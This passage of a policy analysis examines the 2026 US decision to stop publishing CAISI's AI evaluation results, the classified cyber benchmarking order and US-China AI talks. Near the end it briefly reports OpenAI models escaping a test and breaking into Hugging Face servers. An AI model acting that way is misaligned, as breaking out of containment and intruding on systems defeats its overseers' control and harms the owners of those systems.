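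Bucknall and colleagues rate the risks of working together, though, not the risks of publishing. Their four risks don't include a rival learning how strong a country's models are. A joint test of an unreleased model could rate as low-risk on their list, because its questions were harmless and no techniques were shared, and still give a rival its best estimate yet of that model's general ability. Their concern about evaluations giving a rival "a guiding measure" for building dangerous systems applies more to the test than to its scores, since an engineer needs to be able to run the test to measure progress.

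Verification could eventually help with the problem of trust. Bucknall and colleagues count verifiable audits, whose reported results outsiders can confirm, as part of this area. If such methods worked on large models, a government could prove that a model had stayed below a threshold without handing it over. But Bucknall and colleagues describe related methods for formally proving a system's properties as badly underdeveloped for language models.

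### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have held talks on AI that either government could use as a starting point for telling the other about a test result privately. They discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks resumed in September 2026 during trade consultations in the United States. China's Ministry of Commerce called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

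Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and promises another meeting "by November 2026", while Beijing calls it AI and promises one "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

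Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to mentioning test results. In a speech on 10 November, he said the United States expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods rather than scores resembles sharing the written protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rate as least risky. It could become more sensitive if "best practices" came to include techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities.

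The incident channel is the more natural place to report that a model has crossed a threshold. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, and Thurnherr lists such definitions among the things institutes can share most safely. It is unclear whether a test result could count, because a model that performs dangerously well in a laboratory hasn't harmed anyone.

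When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement doesn't require either side to reveal what its models can do.

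Chinese institutions already do some of what an exchange would need. In 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested leading models for dangerous abilities and sorted them into green, yellow and red zones of risk, with none in the red zone. This is close to threshold reporting, with an extra band for early warning. Bucknall and colleagues mention voluntary safety commitments that a Chinese government think-tank issued and several leading Chinese developers signed. They also note that China and the United States both took part in an international scientific report on AI safety, which drew on published research, so neither had to disclose its own test results.

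An exchange of scores would be uneven at first. Chinese scores for open-weight models would be of little use to American officials, who can test those models themselves, while Beijing would gain more from scores for America's closed models tested with their safeguards off. Washington would have a reason to trade only if Beijing offered results for unreleased Chinese models. The two countries' analysts have equal difficulty seeing each other's unreleased models.

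## The United States' decision in 2026 to stop publishing test results

In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The same month President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. The order is public, but almost everything known about the instruction to CAISI comes from unnamed people who talked to reporters. News reports tend to treat the two as one decision despite this difference in evidence.

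### The order of 2 June

In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities. The process must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials, and the agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role.

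The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model qualifies, lend the model to the government for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get early access. Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners, not at public release as press accounts often suggest, so the government could receive a model well over a month before the public does. This section of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models.

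The order does not mention CAISI or public test reports. It classifies one process, which covers only cyber capability. It does not require anyone to withhold CAISI's results on mathematics, software or biology.

### The instruction to CAISI

The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary, officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

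A pause tied to the order's deadlines should have ended around 1 August. But an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so no official statement has yet explained what the instruction covered or how long it was meant to last.

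### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

CAISI had never published much. In early May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

By then, CAISI seems to have published five full reports on named models. Two covered American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it tested with its British counterpart in 2024. The other three covered Chinese models: a group from DeepSeek in September 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that December, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. If all five count toward CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations, it had published at most one in eight. But NIST's wording suggests that the total covers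 tests done under agreements with developers, which would exclude the Chinese models and reduce the share to two in more than 40, or under 5%.

Both reports on American models came out after the companies had released the models. CAISI does not appear to have ever published a score for an unreleased American model, the most sensitive kind of result, so the halt did not stop a leak of such scores.

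### Two reports after the halt

CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's article. The cover is dated 8 July, but the text gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so the report was still being edited on the day of its release. CAISI and the British institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it on 12 August.

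The halt therefore did not cover everything CAISI produced. Officials may have exempted Chinese open-weight models from the start, or they may have cleared these two reports individually. Either way, the withheld results were mostly about American models, including the ones CAISI had tested before release. This policy makes sense if the aim is to keep information from Beijing, since Chinese analysts can run GLM-5.2 themselves. It also suits American companies, because their government still publishes the weaknesses of their Chinese competitors' models but not those of their own.

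American results were not withheld consistently, though. The GLM-5.2 report also contains the scores described earlier for Mythos Preview and other American models with their system-level safeguards off. In the text of the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI mostly gave the American results as averages over "the most cyber-capable models". On average, those models wrote attacks that took full control of the target for 20 of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. As with Model G, leaving out the names does more to protect the companies from each other than to hide how capable the leading American models are.

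### The withheld framework and the lawsuit

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. Officials declined to publish the framework too, although it is unclassified. According to The Next Web, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the participating companies, which are the only outsiders allowed to see the details. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished more than a month after the announcement.

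Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, asked four agencies for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for granting access to models. It explicitly does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so even a complete victory would not make any test scores public.

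The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages, almost all of them blanked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the National Cyber Director's office later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

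Publishing the framework's procedures would tell Beijing very little about what American models can do. Publishing the list of trusted partners would be riskier, because a foreign intelligence service could try to steal a restricted model from the partner with the weakest security. A court could reduce that risk by letting the government black out the names.

### The case for secrecy

According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to restrict the models but a weaker reason to hide their scores, since a criminal needs the model and gains nothing from knowing that it solved 57% of a test. A report that describes which safeguards fail can help criminals, but CAISI published that information about GLM-5.2 in July.

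A much better argument concerns a score for offensive cyber skill on a model not yet on sale. If CAISI tested such a model with its safeguards off and found it far better at writing attacks than any public model, the score would give a rival about 2 bits of information, as in the earlier example.

The rival could also act on the score straight away. Intelligence services collect secret flaws in other countries' software, which become useless to them once repaired. Suppose a rival holds 50 of these flaws and American defenders normally find and fix two a month. If the government and its trusted partners are about to use the new model to fix 20 in a month, a rival that sees the score at the start of that month knows it will soon lose much of its collection and can use those flaws while they still work. Without the score, it might lose them before using them. Its spies could also learn from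 the score which company was the best one to break into, and roughly what tools American hackers may soon have.

Most of this harm ends when the company releases the model and defenders everywhere can use it. The argument therefore supports withholding a cyber score until release, as Thurnherr's framework does, but not ceasing to publish all results on all subjects. It is also a partly hypothetical defence of the June instruction, because CAISI wasn't publishing pre-release scores. The best reply is that the risk was growing. In May the centre had announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and more pre-release tests would produce more results that could be leaked or published by mistake.

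There is a second argument, which officials don't seem to have made in public. CAISI would probably test many of the same models as the NSA. If it published its scores, a rival could compare them with the government's treatment of each model and work out roughly where the secret threshold lies.

### Budd's letter and other objections

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) agreed that the government had to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build models and tests, and that CAISI and the NSA could work together. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

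Budd gave two examples of what the country stood to lose, both CAISI reports on DeepSeek's models. These reports are the easiest to defend because anyone can download the models they cover. Three weeks after the letter, CAISI published another report of the same kind, though nobody has shown that the two are connected. Budd did not address the harder question of what CAISI should publish about American models that only the government has tested.

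The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was warmer towards classified testing. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collected its experts' comments on the day of the order, before anyone had reported the halt. Rosen called the classified benchmarks an important step, but noted that the order left open which factors would set the threshold and how much of that the public would learn. Theo Bearman pointed out that independent testers had no apparent role, and doubted that government testers alone could keep up with the number of new models. O'Brien wanted the NSA to also test models that companies never intend to release. Those are the models whose scores the government has the most reason to keep secret.

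Other critics worry more about who is using the scores than about the scores themselves. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center doubts that the agencies in charge can do the work, since CISA has lost a third of its staff, and fears that companies with access to the president could influence the decisions. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought the new arrangement might bring the centre more money and attention by moving it closer to the president.

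The suspicion about political influence has some support. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the government blocked it in June, and that the results had little effect on the decision. If so, publishing the results would have let outsiders see whether the evidence supported the order. Keeping test results secret is easier to accept when there is some other check on the people who see them.

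### What a rival loses

A rival loses very little when CAISI stops publishing results for models already on sale, since in the earlier example a CAISI score added only about 0.4 bits to the public baseline. Results from tests with safeguards disabled are scarcer, but Britain still publishes them. UK AISI continued to report on Chinese open-weight models in July, and in November it described its tests of OpenAI's newest models with the cyber safeguards disabled. If UK AISI has already published a model's score, a CAISI score would give the rival about 0.1 to 0.5 bits more, depending on how many errors the two scores share. To keep such results from China, the United States would also have to persuade Britain to stop publishing them, or tell the companies not to give UK AISI access.

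| Kind of result | What CAISI had published | Who still publishes it | What a rival loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models on sale, safeguards on | Two reports in 2024 and comparison scores since | Developers, Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI | Almost nothing |
| American models, safeguards off | Some comparison scores | UK AISI, SecureBio | A little |
| Unreleased American models | Apparently nothing | Developers, when they choose to | Nothing it had before |
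| Chinese open-weight models | Several full reports | UK AISI, Epoch AI | A free check on its own models |
| Classified cyber benchmark | It did not exist | Nobody | Nothing it had before |

China's biggest loss is probably the free check that CAISI's private tests gave its developers. If the July reports are the last, Chinese companies will have to build or buy such tests themselves, which they can do.

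The halt does protect future findings. If CAISI had kept publishing and had tested unreleased models or found a dangerous ability that no outside tester had noticed, a rival would have learned something it couldn't get elsewhere. It is hard to say how likely that was, because the centre had kept more than 40 evaluations mostly private for two years without being told to.

### What silence and restrictions give away

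A rival can learn from a missing report if it knows which results CAISI usually publishes. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a new American model is dangerously good at hacking, and CAISI publishes results for 90% of harmless models and no dangerous ones. If no report appears, the rival should raise its estimate to about 71%, because most harmless models would have had a report by then. If CAISI publishes nothing about any American model, the rival learns nothing from the missing report and its estimate stays at 20%.

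This is an advantage of a blanket halt over case-by-case secrecy. American agencies have long used the same approach when they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. They have to refuse even when the answer is harmless, or a refusal would give the answer away. But CAISI's silence already revealed little. With only 5% of harmless results published, the same calculation raises the rival's estimate from 20% to about 21%.

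The government's other actions are much harder to hide than a test score. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, under its export-control powers, to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones and, according to Tom's Hardware, disabled both models for everyone. Within ninety minutes it was public that the government considered something about these models dangerous. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that OpenAI, also at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of vetted partners.

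A rival could easily read too much into these events. Officials justified the June order by citing a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, would do the same things. If Anthropic was right, the order was poor evidence of the model's ability, though it did suggest that officials were nervous. A published score with a margin of error would have been less alarming and probably more accurate.

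The "covered frontier model" label could leak more steadily. The government has not published a list of covered models, but it is hard to hide a period of exclusive access for trusted partners from other customers. Suppose models that later score 1,100 and 1,200 points on a public scale go on sale normally, and one that scores 1,300 goes to trusted partners first. If the restrictions follow the label, the threshold lies between 1,200 and 1,300, a range that covers less than two months of progress at the recent American rate. A rival could then infer from every restricted launch that the new model is above roughly 1,250 points, before anyone outside can test it. The government could blur this signal by changing the threshold from time to time or by restricting some weaker models too, though that would hurt their developers.

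Software fixes are also visible. Trump's order also created a clearing house to coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. A sudden increase in fixes would suggest that someone had started using a much stronger model. Attackers can study the fixes too, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

### Who else loses

American users of AI lose more than Beijing does, because they have fewer ways to replace the missing reports. A foreign intelligence service can pay for access to a model, run its own tests and try to steal what it can't buy, but a rural hospital can't do any of that. Trump's order calls for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get better AI tools to defend themselves, and they will have to choose those tools without the government's results. The Associated Press compared this with car safety, where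 the government crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

Researchers lose a source of evidence that doesn't depend on the developers. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into servers at the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that the people now working on that failure can't tell whether the government's framework tests for it.

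The decision also deprives allies of information. The American government can share classified results with close intelligence partners, including Britain, Canada and Australia, which also belong to the International Network. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Kenya and the European Union are not among these partners and may have relied more on what CAISI published.

CAISI may lose influence and staff. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Many talented testers will prefer an employer that lets them publish. CAISI had about $15 million this year, including part of a loan, and it's difficult to persuade Congress to spend more on work that its members can't read.

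Outsiders will also be unable to correct the NSA's classified benchmark. Critics of CAISI's eight-month estimate could show which tests produced most of the gap, and the joint tests exposed Singapore's six-point scoring error on GSM8K. An error that size in a secret benchmark could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, and the developer might never find out why.
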